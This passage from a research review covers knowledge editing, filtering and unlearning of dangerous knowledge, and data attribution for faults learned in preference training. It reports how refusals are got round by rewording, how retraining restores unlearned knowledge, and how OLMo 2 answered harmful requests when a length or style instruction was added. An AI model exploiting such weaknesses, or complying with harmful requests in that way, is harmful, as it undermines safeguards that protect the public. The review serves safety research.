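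Guo and colleagues found this stage for 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football. At each layer they trained a linear probe to predict an athlete's sport from the activations. In Gemma-7B the probe's accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7, so the MLPs in those layers were probably adding information about the sport. General facts have too many possible answers for such a probe, so for these they first identified the components that act directly on the answer, then looked for the earlier MLPs that feed into those components.

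They next fine-tuned only the lookup MLPs. The training rewarded the new answers, correct answers to other questions and good predictions on ordinary text. For comparison, they applied the same training to the whole model, to all the MLPs, and to components chosen by causal tracing, by attribution patching (a faster approximation of causal tracing) or at random.

In an earlier version of the paper, Guo and colleagues edited Gemma-7B to name golf as the sport of 16 athletes. The first two columns of figures in the table show how often the edited model still gave the athlete's original sport, so lower is better.

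| Components trained | Original sport, trained wording (%) | Original sport, multiple choice (%) | Other athletes correct (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.1 | 10.8 | 97.0 | 61.1 |
| Causal tracing | 58.6 | 94.5 | 99.4 | 61.3 |
| Attribution patching | 44.7 | 89.5 | 99.8 | 61.2 |
| Random components | 88.3 | 87.5 | 98.8 | 61.4 |
| All MLPs | 0.1 | 16.6 | 96.5 | 57.4 |
| Whole model | 35.4 | 15.5 | 89.0 | 57.3 |

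On multiple-choice questions, the edits guided by causal tracing did no better than random edits. Training the whole model came close to the lookup edit on that test, but it damaged the model's knowledge of other athletes and lowered its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. In a second model, Gemma-2-9B, edited on 16 facts from CounterFact, the model still chose the original answer 29.5% of the time after the lookup edit, 41.1% after whole-model training and 48.1% after the edits guided by causal tracing. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

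Some methods in the table failed even on the wording they had trained on, which suggests that their settings were poorly chosen. In the later version, Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate for the main types of localisation and added a third model, Llama-3-8B. All the methods then did about equally well on the trained wording. On multiple-choice questions about athletes whose sport had been edited, the lookup edit still beat the others by more than 40% at producing the new sport.

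They also tested durability by retraining the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then asking about the other half. Up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. A possible explanation is that the tracing-based edits left the original sport in the early layers, where probes could still read it almost perfectly.

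The advantage did not appear on every task. When the researchers reassigned all the athletes in one sport to golf, most methods did about equally well, and the lookup edit was only slightly better on multiple choice. On CounterFact, retraining restored almost nothing after any of the edits, so that test couldn't distinguish between the methods.

This partly answers the objection from Hase and colleagues, who found that tracing doesn't predict whether an edit takes effect. Guo and colleagues agree with that finding, but claim that understanding the stages of recall helps an edit survive new question formats and retraining. Their localisation is much coarser than ROME's. For the 16 CounterFact facts, it covered the MLPs of eleven layers in Gemma-2-9B, or about 1.1 billion parameters, and someone had to work out by hand which layers belonged to the lookup stage.

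The comparison also leaves out an obvious data intervention, which is to train the whole model on many different wordings of the new fact, including multiple choice. The edits to athletes' sports were trained on one sentence pattern, "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of", and then tested on multiple-choice questions. More varied training data might have closed much of the gap without any internal analysis.

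### Restating facts in the training data

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) show in *Physics of Language Models* how much the wording of the training data can matter. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography with their date and city of birth, university, subject studied, employer and place of work. They trained small language models from scratch on these biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people. They tested the models on the other half, so a correct answer had to come from the biography.

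With one biography per person, the models memorised the texts but could rarely answer questions about them. Larger models and longer training did not help. A companion paper on knowledge manipulation, also called *Physics of Language Models* (2023), gives the average accuracy as 9.7%. Accuracy was over 96.6% when each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences in random order.

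Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. After training on varied texts, which repaired the failure, the models encoded a person's details almost entirely in the activations for the name, so a question that mentions the name can retrieve them. Models trained on a single text about each person spread the details over the other words of the biography, which a question doesn't contain. For instance, a model that has always read about someone's employer straight after her degree subject can learn to predict the employer from the whole preceding passage.

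Allen-Zhu and Li write that even a small language model can produce the varied texts, because rewriting doesn't require knowledge of the facts, and that even shuffling sentences or translating them into French helps. Rewriting the biographies of only some of the people also raised accuracy for the rest. Another option is to mix questions and answers into the original training. With one biography per person, this gave 86.6% accuracy on people whose questions were left out of training.

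Timing matters, because fine-tuning on questions after pretraining did not enable models to recall facts they had learned from a single text. A developer with a finished model could try continued pretraining, which resumes the original next-word training on new text, here many restatements of the correct fact. The biography experiments don't measure how well this would work, since they taught new facts to untrained models and never overwrote a wrong one. In a real training set, old articles naming the former chief executive would compete with the new text unless someone removed them or added dates to them. Too much additional text can also do harm, as it did in Wang and Chen's experiments.

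### Related facts, repeated edits and cost

If the Space Needle moved to Paris, it would also be in France, and visitors would pay in euros. CounterFact's rewordings don't test such consequences. On benchmarks that do, such as RippleEdits and MQuAKE, some edited models give the new answer but contradict it on related facts or fail to use it in multi-step reasoning. Edited models can also output claims that don't follow from the edit. After Meng and colleagues used ROME to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine.

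An edit also changes a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. The equivalent data repair is to add sentences that begin with the city and end with the landmark. Restating the fact in its original order may not be enough. Allen-Zhu and Li's successful models stored a person's details at the name, so a question that starts from a birth date might still fail, but all of their test questions start from the name. Both methods require someone to list the related facts and the directions that matter, though a writer can put many of them into one passage, while ROME needs a separate edit for each.

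Repeated editing can damage a model because each correction also slightly changes the model's output for other subjects. Suppose an unrelated subject scores 0.01 against the key of every edit. Each edit then shifts its output by 1% of a correction. After 1,000 edits to the same matrix, the shifts would add up to ten full corrections if they all pointed the same way, or about a third of one (0.01 × √1,000) if they pointed in random directions. Researchers have observed such interference and forgetting after long series of edits. ROME changes one fact at a time, and Meng and colleagues say they intended it for studying how models store knowledge, not for large-scale use. MEMIT spreads its changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts together. A later method, AlphaEdit, restricts each change to directions that should leave existing knowledge intact. Guo and colleagues edited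 64 CounterFact facts in four batches of 16 and found the result slightly more robust than editing all 64 together, but 64 edits are too few to show what happens after thousands.

Recent work gives little reason to treat ROME as a routine repair. It failed in Han and colleagues' experiment on mathematical reasoning, although it was not designed for that. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests whether editing can change a model's moral judgements, skips causal tracing and applies ROME at the default layer of a software toolkit. That shortcut is reasonable given Hase and colleagues' results. The paper's main experiments use GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, with a smaller test on Llama-2-7B, so they can't show how well editing works on today's largest models.

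For a single urgent correction, editing takes much less compute than retraining. Once the engineers have estimated C, they only need to compute a key, search for a value and apply the formula. Fine-tuning on a single sentence also takes little compute, but it did badly in Meng and colleagues' comparison. Retraining becomes more attractive when thousands of facts are out of date, because one training run can cover them all, with older text mixed in to limit forgetting. Five restatements of each of 5,000 facts, at 100 tokens per restatement, come to 2.5 million tokens, about 7% of the 35 million that Wang and Chen used in one of their repairs. The developers would still have to check rewordings, related facts and similar subjects, as they would after 5,000 edits.

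Both routes assume that the developer wants the model to know the right answer. If developers don't want the model to know about a topic at all, for example because it is dangerous, they can filter it out of the pretraining text. For facts that change every week, such as prices or office-holders, it may be better to put a current document into the prompt than to change the parameters.

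## Dangerous knowledge: filtering training text or removing it afterwards

A language model trained on much of the public web may learn things its developer doesn't want it to know, such as facts that could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer can filter the relevant text out of the pretraining data or suppress the knowledge in the finished model.

The simplest form of suppression is to fine-tune the model to refuse certain requests. The knowledge stays in the model, and people often find wordings that get round the refusal. Unlearning methods go further by changing the model's internal representations. One, RMU, fine-tunes a few layers so that activations for text on the unwanted topic move towards a random vector, while activations for other text stay close to their original values. Another, circuit breaking, trains small add-on matrices that turn the activations for unwanted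 text at right angles to their original direction.

Both methods leave most of the original parameters unchanged, so later training can often bring the knowledge back, as it did to some extent in Guo and colleagues' tests. This is most serious for open-weight models, because anyone can download the parameters and train them further, and the developer can't recall the copies. If a model never learned the material, someone would have to find suitable text and train the model on it.

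### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each model read 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion more in a final stage with extra scientific articles and instructions. The filter had two stages:

1. A blocklist contains 6,178 technical terms, which another language model extracted from papers on the unwanted topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training set. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this check.
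2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the remaining documents and decides which to delete.

The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document with two or more listed terms, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in the final stage. The "weak" filter worked the same way in pretraining but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 5.0% of documents. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once, so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

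O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. A model can score 46% on the original set by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly without seeing the question. In a second test, they presented each answer to the model separately, calculated the probability it assigned to each, and counted the most probable one as its choice. Guessing scores 25% on both tests.

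| Training data | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice (%) | WMDP-Bio, answers scored separately (%) | MMLU (%) | Average of four general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

Filtering brought the second score down to about chance and did little harm to general ability. The multiple-choice scores remained nine or ten points above chance, perhaps because the options still contained clues to the answers. The unfiltered model also had fairly little dangerous knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B, a widely used open model of similar size, scored 64.6% on the same multiple-choice questions, so the experiment doesn't show how well filtering would work on a more capable model.

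Before any further training, circuit breaking performed about as well as filtering, and slightly better on the multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text, without aiming to teach them biology. This quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the methods applied after training could withstand.

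O'Brien and colleagues point out that this is not a large amount in absolute terms, because anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing time. The WMDP datasets and tests, which cover only harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, cost over $200,000 to make.

### What a filter misses

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on paper abstracts and tested the models with and without the abstract. The filtered models performed well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking made models worse at using such passages, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination held up when an attacker used both retraining and supplied text. A person who can find the right passage may not need the model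 much. If a model stays on the developer's servers, its ability to use supplied text could even be useful, since the developer could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive documents.

The filter also makes mistakes. On a labelled test set, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The classifier reduced false alarms but did not eliminate them. The documents that the weak filter deleted from the final stage included an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news report on oil prices and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying.

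Adding false information didn't help. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote the relevant papers with deliberate errors and mixed them into a model's filtered training data, hoping to make the model harder to teach the unwanted topics. Its scores on those topics often rose, possibly because the text familiarised it with the vocabulary of the test questions.

Filtering may also work only for knowledge. Other researchers had removed toxic text from pretraining data and found that the models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues retested one such model, with 1.7 billion parameters. Compared with an unfiltered model, it was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning and much easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. They hypothesise that precise facts come from a few documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests needs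 no special knowledge and can arise from many kinds of text.

### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole article, even if only one sentence is about the unwanted topic. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

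Rathi and Radford tested two versions of token filtering. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but training doesn't reward it for predicting them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. When they varied how much text they filtered, token filtering damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge.

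The advantage grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. This measure may favour token filtering, which acts directly on the prediction of medical tokens, so Rathi and Radford also asked the models questions. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Both kinds of filtering brought scores on two sets of medical exam questions close to chance. Another language model graded the answers to common health questions. By its grades, token filtering reduced correctness at least tenfold, and document filtering had a smaller effect.

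A model can learn to refuse medical questions even when medical text has been filtered from its training data. After refusal training, the model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered other questions normally. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model only has to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. This would also explain why filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease.

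Labelling single tokens by hand would be impractical, so Rathi and Radford used an existing sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. They selected about 600 features with medical descriptions and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. With these labels they trained a much smaller classifier to label the whole training set. Analysing one model's internals helped to choose the training data for another. The autoencoder was useful but not essential, since classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents produced only slightly worse filters.

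When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by deleting more text, but the model then needs more training to recover the useful knowledge it loses.

### Deciding in advance where knowledge will go

Gradient routing, which Cloud and four colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024), is another way to deal with missing labels. It trains the model on the unwanted text but controls which parameters learn from it, by blocking some of the gradients that would normally update the others. Engineers can then delete the parameters that hold the unwanted knowledge.

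Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. In their main experiment, they tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units for biology. If θ_f stands for the reserved parameters and θ_r for the rest, the training works as follows:

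1. For an article labelled as biology, the model makes its predictions with all its parameters, but the gradient (g_f, g_r) becomes (g_f, 0), so only θ_f changes.
2. For a sample of articles labelled as other subjects, the engineers switch θ_f off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without it.
3. For all remaining articles, which may include some unrecognised biology, training proceeds as usual.
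4. After training, the engineers set θ_f to zero.

With this method, the engineers choose before training begins where the model will store the knowledge, so they don't have to search for it as they would in mechanistic localisation. This avoids the problem that Hase and colleagues found with causal tracing. Like a filter, though, the method needs labels and has to be in place from the start.

Its main advantage is that it can also remove knowledge learned from unlabelled examples. Once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise in biology, an unlabelled biology article tends to update them more than the other parameters. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew as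 much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have trained on all 144 million tokens. This leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

Shilov and colleagues varied how much Spanish text was left unlabelled and how much English text was wrongly labelled as Spanish. Gradient masking removed more of the model's Spanish than filtering did, except when every Spanish story was labelled, but in most cases it also made the model somewhat worse at English. Filtering is therefore the better choice if the labels are complete.

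On Wikipedia, the weak filter deleted only articles labelled as biology, while the strict one also deleted those labelled as medicine, chemistry or environmental science. The table shows how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model's performance on each kind of text. A high number is good for biology and bad for other text, and a negative number means the filtered model did better than the unfiltered one.

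| Test text | Weak filter (%) | Strict filter (%) | Gradient masking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95 | 96 | 99 |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7 | 67 | 38 |
| Culture, geography, history | −10 | −15 | 5 |

Gradient masking removed the most biology and kept more of the related subjects than the strict filter did. The filters did better on general subjects because the computation saved on biology was used for other articles. But both filters removed whole articles, whereas a token filter might have removed the biology from medical articles and kept the rest. The comparison therefore probably overstates the advantage of gradient masking over filtering.

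Filtering and gradient masking were about equally durable. When Shilov and colleagues retrained the models on biology, the RMU model reached the level of an unfiltered model in 50 steps. The weakly filtered model took 325 steps, and the strictly filtered and gradient-masked models both took 350. The gap between RMU and document filtering was much smaller in Rathi and Radford's largest models, where restoring the knowledge took only 1.5 times as much text after document filtering as after RMU, compared with 13 times as much after token removal. These ratios come from different topics, filters and model sizes, but all three studies found that knowledge left out of training took longer to restore than knowledge suppressed afterwards.

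The evidence for gradient masking is preliminary. Shilov and colleagues measured how well the models predict text but did not test how well they perform tasks. They also expect that, as with filtering, a model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

### What each method costs

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that building their two-stage filter and applying it to all the training text would add only 0.83% to the computation for one model, equivalent to roughly 130 GPU-hours on top of a training run of about 15,600. For gradient masking, the 5% penalty on general subjects would be equivalent to about 780 GPU-hours if it held for a model of that size, which nobody has tested.

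The larger cost is having to train from the beginning. The computing contract for all the pretraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* cost $476,000, and today's leading models are far larger than the ones in that study. A developer about to train a new model anyway pays only for the filter, but one repairing a finished model has to pay for the whole run again. Unlearning takes far less computation. Shilov and colleagues applied RMU in 250 steps with batches of four texts, whereas pretraining the same model had taken 9,689 steps with batches of 512.

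Some developers will want a second version that keeps the knowledge, for example for vetted medical researchers. Gradient masking can in principle provide both versions from one run, since the model before deletion has also been trained on the unwanted text. In the main Wikipedia experiment, however, that model did poorly on biology, with a penalty of 85%. A looser version of the method reduced the penalty to 30% but removed less biology (88% instead of 99%). With a filter, the developer can train the public version first and later train a copy on the missing material, which Rathi and Radford expect to cost much less than a second full run.

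Filtering and gradient masking both require the developer to name the dangerous topics before training starts. If someone discovers a new risk after release, unlearning is the only quick option, and for an open-weight model it can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

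## Contaminated preference data in OLMo 2

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The model refused requests for harmful text, such as insults or false rumours, but complied with some of them when the user added an innocuous instruction about the length or style of the answer. Data meant to improve the model's answers caused this fault, which nobody had thought to filter for.

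To measure the fault, they took 120 prompts of this form from real users' conversations with chatbots and had the model answer each one 100 times. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, judged 7.63% of the answers harmful. A person who checked 500 of its judgements agreed with 90.6%. The rate of harmful answers varied widely between prompts. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a later account from the interpretability company where Aranguri works, includes one request that drew a harmful answer 95% of the time. The average rate was 25% in the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2.

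People often ask for short or formal answers, so ordinary use could trigger the fault. A safety test that presents harmful requests without such instructions would miss it.

### How preference training taught the fault

After pretraining, Ai2 trained OLMo 2 on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. After this step, the model refused almost all of these requests, with or without the added instruction. Ai2 then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, and Xiao and Aranguri compared the model just before and just after it. Each DPO training example is a prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected one. DPO adjusts the parameters to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, so the model learns whatever tends to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones.

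Ai2 produced its 378,341 pairs automatically. For each prompt, it collected answers from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. The highest-graded answer became the preferred one, and a random one of the rest became the rejected one. When one model complied with a harmful request and another refused, GPT-4o sometimes graded the compliant answer higher. In other pairs, the preferred answer was a refusal, in some cases even of a harmless request, such as one for a sarcastic review of a children's programme.

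Leaving out preference training would have avoided the fault, but that training had also raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 53.8% to 72.5%. The engineers therefore needed to find the pairs that caused the fault and keep the rest.

### Comparing a behaviour with a training pair

The method that Xiao and Aranguri developed for this is a form of data attribution based on activations. It represents both the behaviour and each training pair as a difference between two sets of activations, then compares the differences:

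1. Take a prompt p that the model answered harmlessly before preference training (r₀) and harmfully after it (r₁).
2. Run both answers through the model as it was before preference training, and average the activations at one layer over the words of each answer. Writing this average as ā, the behaviour difference is b = ā(p, r₁) − ā(p, r₀).
3. For a training pair with prompt q, preferred answer r⁺ and rejected answer r⁻, compute d = ā(q, r⁺) − ā(q, r⁻) in the same way.
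4. Score the pair by the cosine similarity of the two differences,

score = (b · d) / (‖b‖ ‖d‖).

The score is 1 if the differences point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. With only two activations, a behaviour difference of (3, 4) and a pair difference of (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Swapping the pair's preferred and rejected answers would change this to −0.96. A high score suggests that training on the pair pushes the model towards the unwanted behaviour.

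A single prompt would give a noisy estimate of b, so Xiao and Aranguri averaged it over 150 prompts. They had another model write 8,000 harmful requests and kept those that OLMo 2 answered harmfully only after preference training and only when a formatting instruction was added. To check the average, they steered the model from before preference training by adding twice the average to its activations at layer 20. The share of harmful answers rose from 0% to 29% for requests with a formatting instruction and hardly changed for requests without one. The direction therefore represents this particular fault more than harmfulness in general.

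The highest-ranked pairs scored about 0.59. They contained harmful or explicit requests, often with detailed instructions about tone and format. The preferred answer complied, while the rejected one refused.

### Three diagnoses, one kind of repair

For comparison, Xiao and Aranguri ranked the same pairs in two other ways. One was LESS, a gradient-based attribution method. It estimates how training on each pair, and on each of the 150 examples of the fault, would shift the model's parameters, and gives the highest ranks to pairs that would shift them in the same direction as the examples would. To save computation, they calculated gradients only for a small set of add-on parameters and compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers.

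For the other ranking, GPT-5-mini read both answers in every pair, rated each answer's toxicity from 0 to 100, and ranked the pairs by how much more toxic the preferred answer was. This ranking used no information from inside OLMo 2.

Whichever ranking they used, Xiao and Aranguri repaired the model by changing the training data. They either removed the top-ranked pairs or swapped the two answers in each pair, then repeated the preference training from the same starting point. The experiment therefore measures how much internal analysis helps with diagnosis, separately from repair. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after retraining. The unrepaired model's figure was 7.63%.

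| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Relabel 3,000 | Relabel 12,000 | Relabel 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Gradients | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Language model reading the data | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |

In their abstract, Xiao and Aranguri report that the activation method outperforms the other two, with reductions of 63% for removal and 78% for relabelling. Those figures come from the largest interventions, which changed about 8% of the dataset. When they removed only 3,000 pairs, both other methods did better than the activation method, and plain reading of the data did best. A variant of the judge that also rated how well each answer followed instructions did slightly better, at 3.17%. The activation method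 needed to remove four times as many pairs to reach a similar result.

Removing more pairs did not improve the judge's results, which suggests that its first 3,000 already included most of the damaging pairs it could recognise. The gradient ranking performed much worse at 30,000. Xiao and Aranguri suggest, but did not test, that gradients measure how sensitive the model is to individual examples and become noisy for pairs unlike the fault, while similarity in activations reflects meaning and stays reliable further down the list.

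Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Random removal produced rates from 6.67% to 8.18%, and the published error margins cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. GPT-5-mini also measured the final results. This may favour a ranking based on its own toxicity judgements, although it helped to select the 150 examples for the other methods too.

The relabelling results are harder to interpret. With 12,000 pairs, random relabelling worked better than relabelling the pairs that the activation method chose. With 30,000, random relabelling lowered the harmful rate to 4.96%, so much of the improvement at that size may not depend on finding the right pairs. Random relabelling may weaken everything that preference training teaches, including the fault. The GSM8K scores fit this explanation, since they fell from 72.5% to between 68.2% and 69.4% after each method's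 largest relabelling, and to 68.5% after random relabelling. Removing pairs caused no clear loss in mathematics.

### What the diagnosis costs

Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with activations, $320 with gradients and $500 with GPT-5-mini. Goodfire notes that the activation method is cheaper once someone has built the behaviour direction, which took a lot of work. OLMo 2 answered the 8,000 requests 100 times each, before and after preference training, with and without a formatting instruction. GPT-5-mini then had to score 3.2 million answers, about four times as many as it read to rank the whole dataset. At the same price per answer, the scoring would cost roughly $2,100. The gradient method would share this cost because it used the same 150 examples, so having GPT-5-mini read the data was probably the cheapest way to diagnose this one fault.

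The comparison changes if a developer wants to investigate many faults, because the pair differences don't depend on the behaviour. Engineers can compute them once and compare them with any number of directions, whereas a judge has to read the data again for each new question. Every repair also requires another training run, which can cost more than the diagnosis.

### Dropping whole sources

Because Ai2 had recorded which model wrote each answer, Xiao and Aranguri could also look for bad sources. For each of the 20 models, they calculated the share of its preferred answers that appeared among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. They then removed every pair with an answer from one of the four models with the largest shares.

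This left a harmful rate of 2.33% with the activation ranking, 3.28% with gradients and 3.03% with the judge. The best result was 1.17%, from a variant that compares each pair with the 150 behaviour differences separately and keeps the highest score. GSM8K accuracy was 74.2% after this repair, so removing so much data had not harmed the model's mathematics.

The rankings identified different models, however, and dropping those models removed very different amounts of data. The four models behind the best result had written 92,622 of the preferred answers, nearly a quarter of the total, while the judge's four had written 32,099. Xiao and Aranguri report no control that drops four models at random, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the choice of models and how much from the amount removed. Removing whole models is also a crude repair. InternLM-2.5-20B had the largest share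 in the activation ranking, yet only 1.87% of its preferred answers were among the top 3,000 pairs, compared with about 0.8% for every model if those pairs had been spread evenly.

### Looking for faults without a description

All three rankings require someone to already know about the fault. Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find faults without describing them first. They took random user prompts, computed how the model's answers had changed during preference training, and scored each change against a random sample of training pairs. They then grouped prompts and pairs with similar patterns of scores and read the groups.

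In one group, the model had learned to use more bold text, and a check on 500 prompts confirmed a rise from about 1.1 bold markers per answer to 6.1. In another, it gave longer replies to short greetings. In a third, it had begun to accept harmful requests, including some with formatting instructions.

The paper presents the OLMo 2 fault as a discovery of this method. Goodfire says more cautiously that the researchers first noticed it in the conversation data, where many prompts had the same unusual format. It does not claim that grouping alone would have rediscovered the fault, since the relevant group mixes it with general compliance. The method did find a new problem in the next-generation model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. On a set of harmful role-play prompts, preference training had raised the share of harmful answers from 39.3% to 70.0%.

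### Attribution to concepts and components

Gradients and activations are more closely related than the two rankings suggest. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start from influence functions, which estimate the effect of a training example z on a behaviour φ as

∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z), up to sign.

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the example z, ∇φ is the gradient of the behaviour φ, and H is a matrix describing how the loss curves as the parameters change. Usually φ is the loss on one answer, so the method tends to pick training examples that share that answer's wording. Kowal and colleagues instead use φ = v · a, the strength of a chosen direction v in the model's activations a. The direction can represent a broad trait such as malice.

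They then simplify the formula by ignoring H and the details of how parameters affect activations. This leaves roughly v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]. Xiao and Aranguri's score has nearly the same form, but it subtracts the rejected answer and adjusts for length. Their method can therefore be seen as a low-compute approximation that leaves out how training would change the parameters.

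An even simpler version, v · a(training answer), gave the best result on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a public collection of conversations written by people. Training on all the data raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its harm score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the safest 5% gave the same instruction-following score and a harm score of 0.8. This version was about 20 times faster than influence functions. In tests on emergent misalignment, however, it sometimes failed when the training data and test questions covered different subjects.

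In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced a component of the model, rather than a behaviour, back to the training data. They studied induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern. If B followed A earlier in a text, the head makes B more likely after the next A. They calculated each training example's influence on the head using only the head's parameters, and retrained four small models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. Deleting the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, slowed the formation of induction heads, and repeating them sped it up. Random changes of the same size had no such effect.

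In both cases, though, the heads eventually became about equally strong. Many ordinary texts contain repetition, so the model could still learn the mechanism from the remaining examples. A developer who deletes the most influential examples of an unwanted behaviour may likewise only delay that behaviour.

### How far the result extends

Xiao and Aranguri tested repairs on only one fault in one model. They acknowledge this limit and say it is partly because few competitive models have published preference data and intermediate versions. Their 120 test prompts also share a narrow format. The repairs still worked with more varied formatting instructions, but that check used only ten prompts.

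Independent work on OLMo 3 suggests that filtering training data may work less well for other faults. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee studied seven behaviours that appeared during supervised fine-tuning, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked 25,000 training examples using probes, activations, gradients and a language-model judge, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Even deleting every bold marker from the training text did not make the retrained model use bold text less often.

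Refusal was the clear exception: removing the examples that probes or the judge selected reduced it, and adding such examples to a model trained only on coding problems brought it back. The OLMo 2 fault also concerned refusal, so it may have been unusually easy to repair by removing data. Training only on coding problems still produced most of the other behaviours, though some were weaker. Rosser and Lee think the model had already learned these habits in earlier training, and that almost any fine-tuning as an assistant brings them out.

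Their experiment was smaller than a normal training run, using a 1% sample of the data and add-on parameters instead of full fine-tuning. When Rosser and Lee planted a known cause in the data, the judge found 97% of the harmful examples, the probe 76% and gradients 71%. A ranking can therefore work well when a distinct set of examples causes the fault, but fail when the cause is spread across the dataset or lies in an earlier stage.

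In a larger follow-up, *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) try to find such faults before training starts. They use sparse autoencoder features to identify concepts that are significantly more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones. Engineers can then use this internal analysis to remove the pairs responsible or change the training signal. For example, they can replace the reward r with r − λs, where s measures how strongly an answer expresses the unwanted concept and λ sets the size of the penalty.

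Goodfire applied the approach to Dolci, the preference dataset for OLMo 3, which contains about 260,000 pairs. Training on it had made models more willing to answer harmful requests, and Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* traces this partly to pairs that present such requests as fiction. The company reports that its repairs prevented the loss of safety and kept the gains in general performance. The repairs only partly reduced another fault, in which models invented web links in answers about sensitive topics. Goodfire sells a product based on these methods, so independent tests would be valuable.

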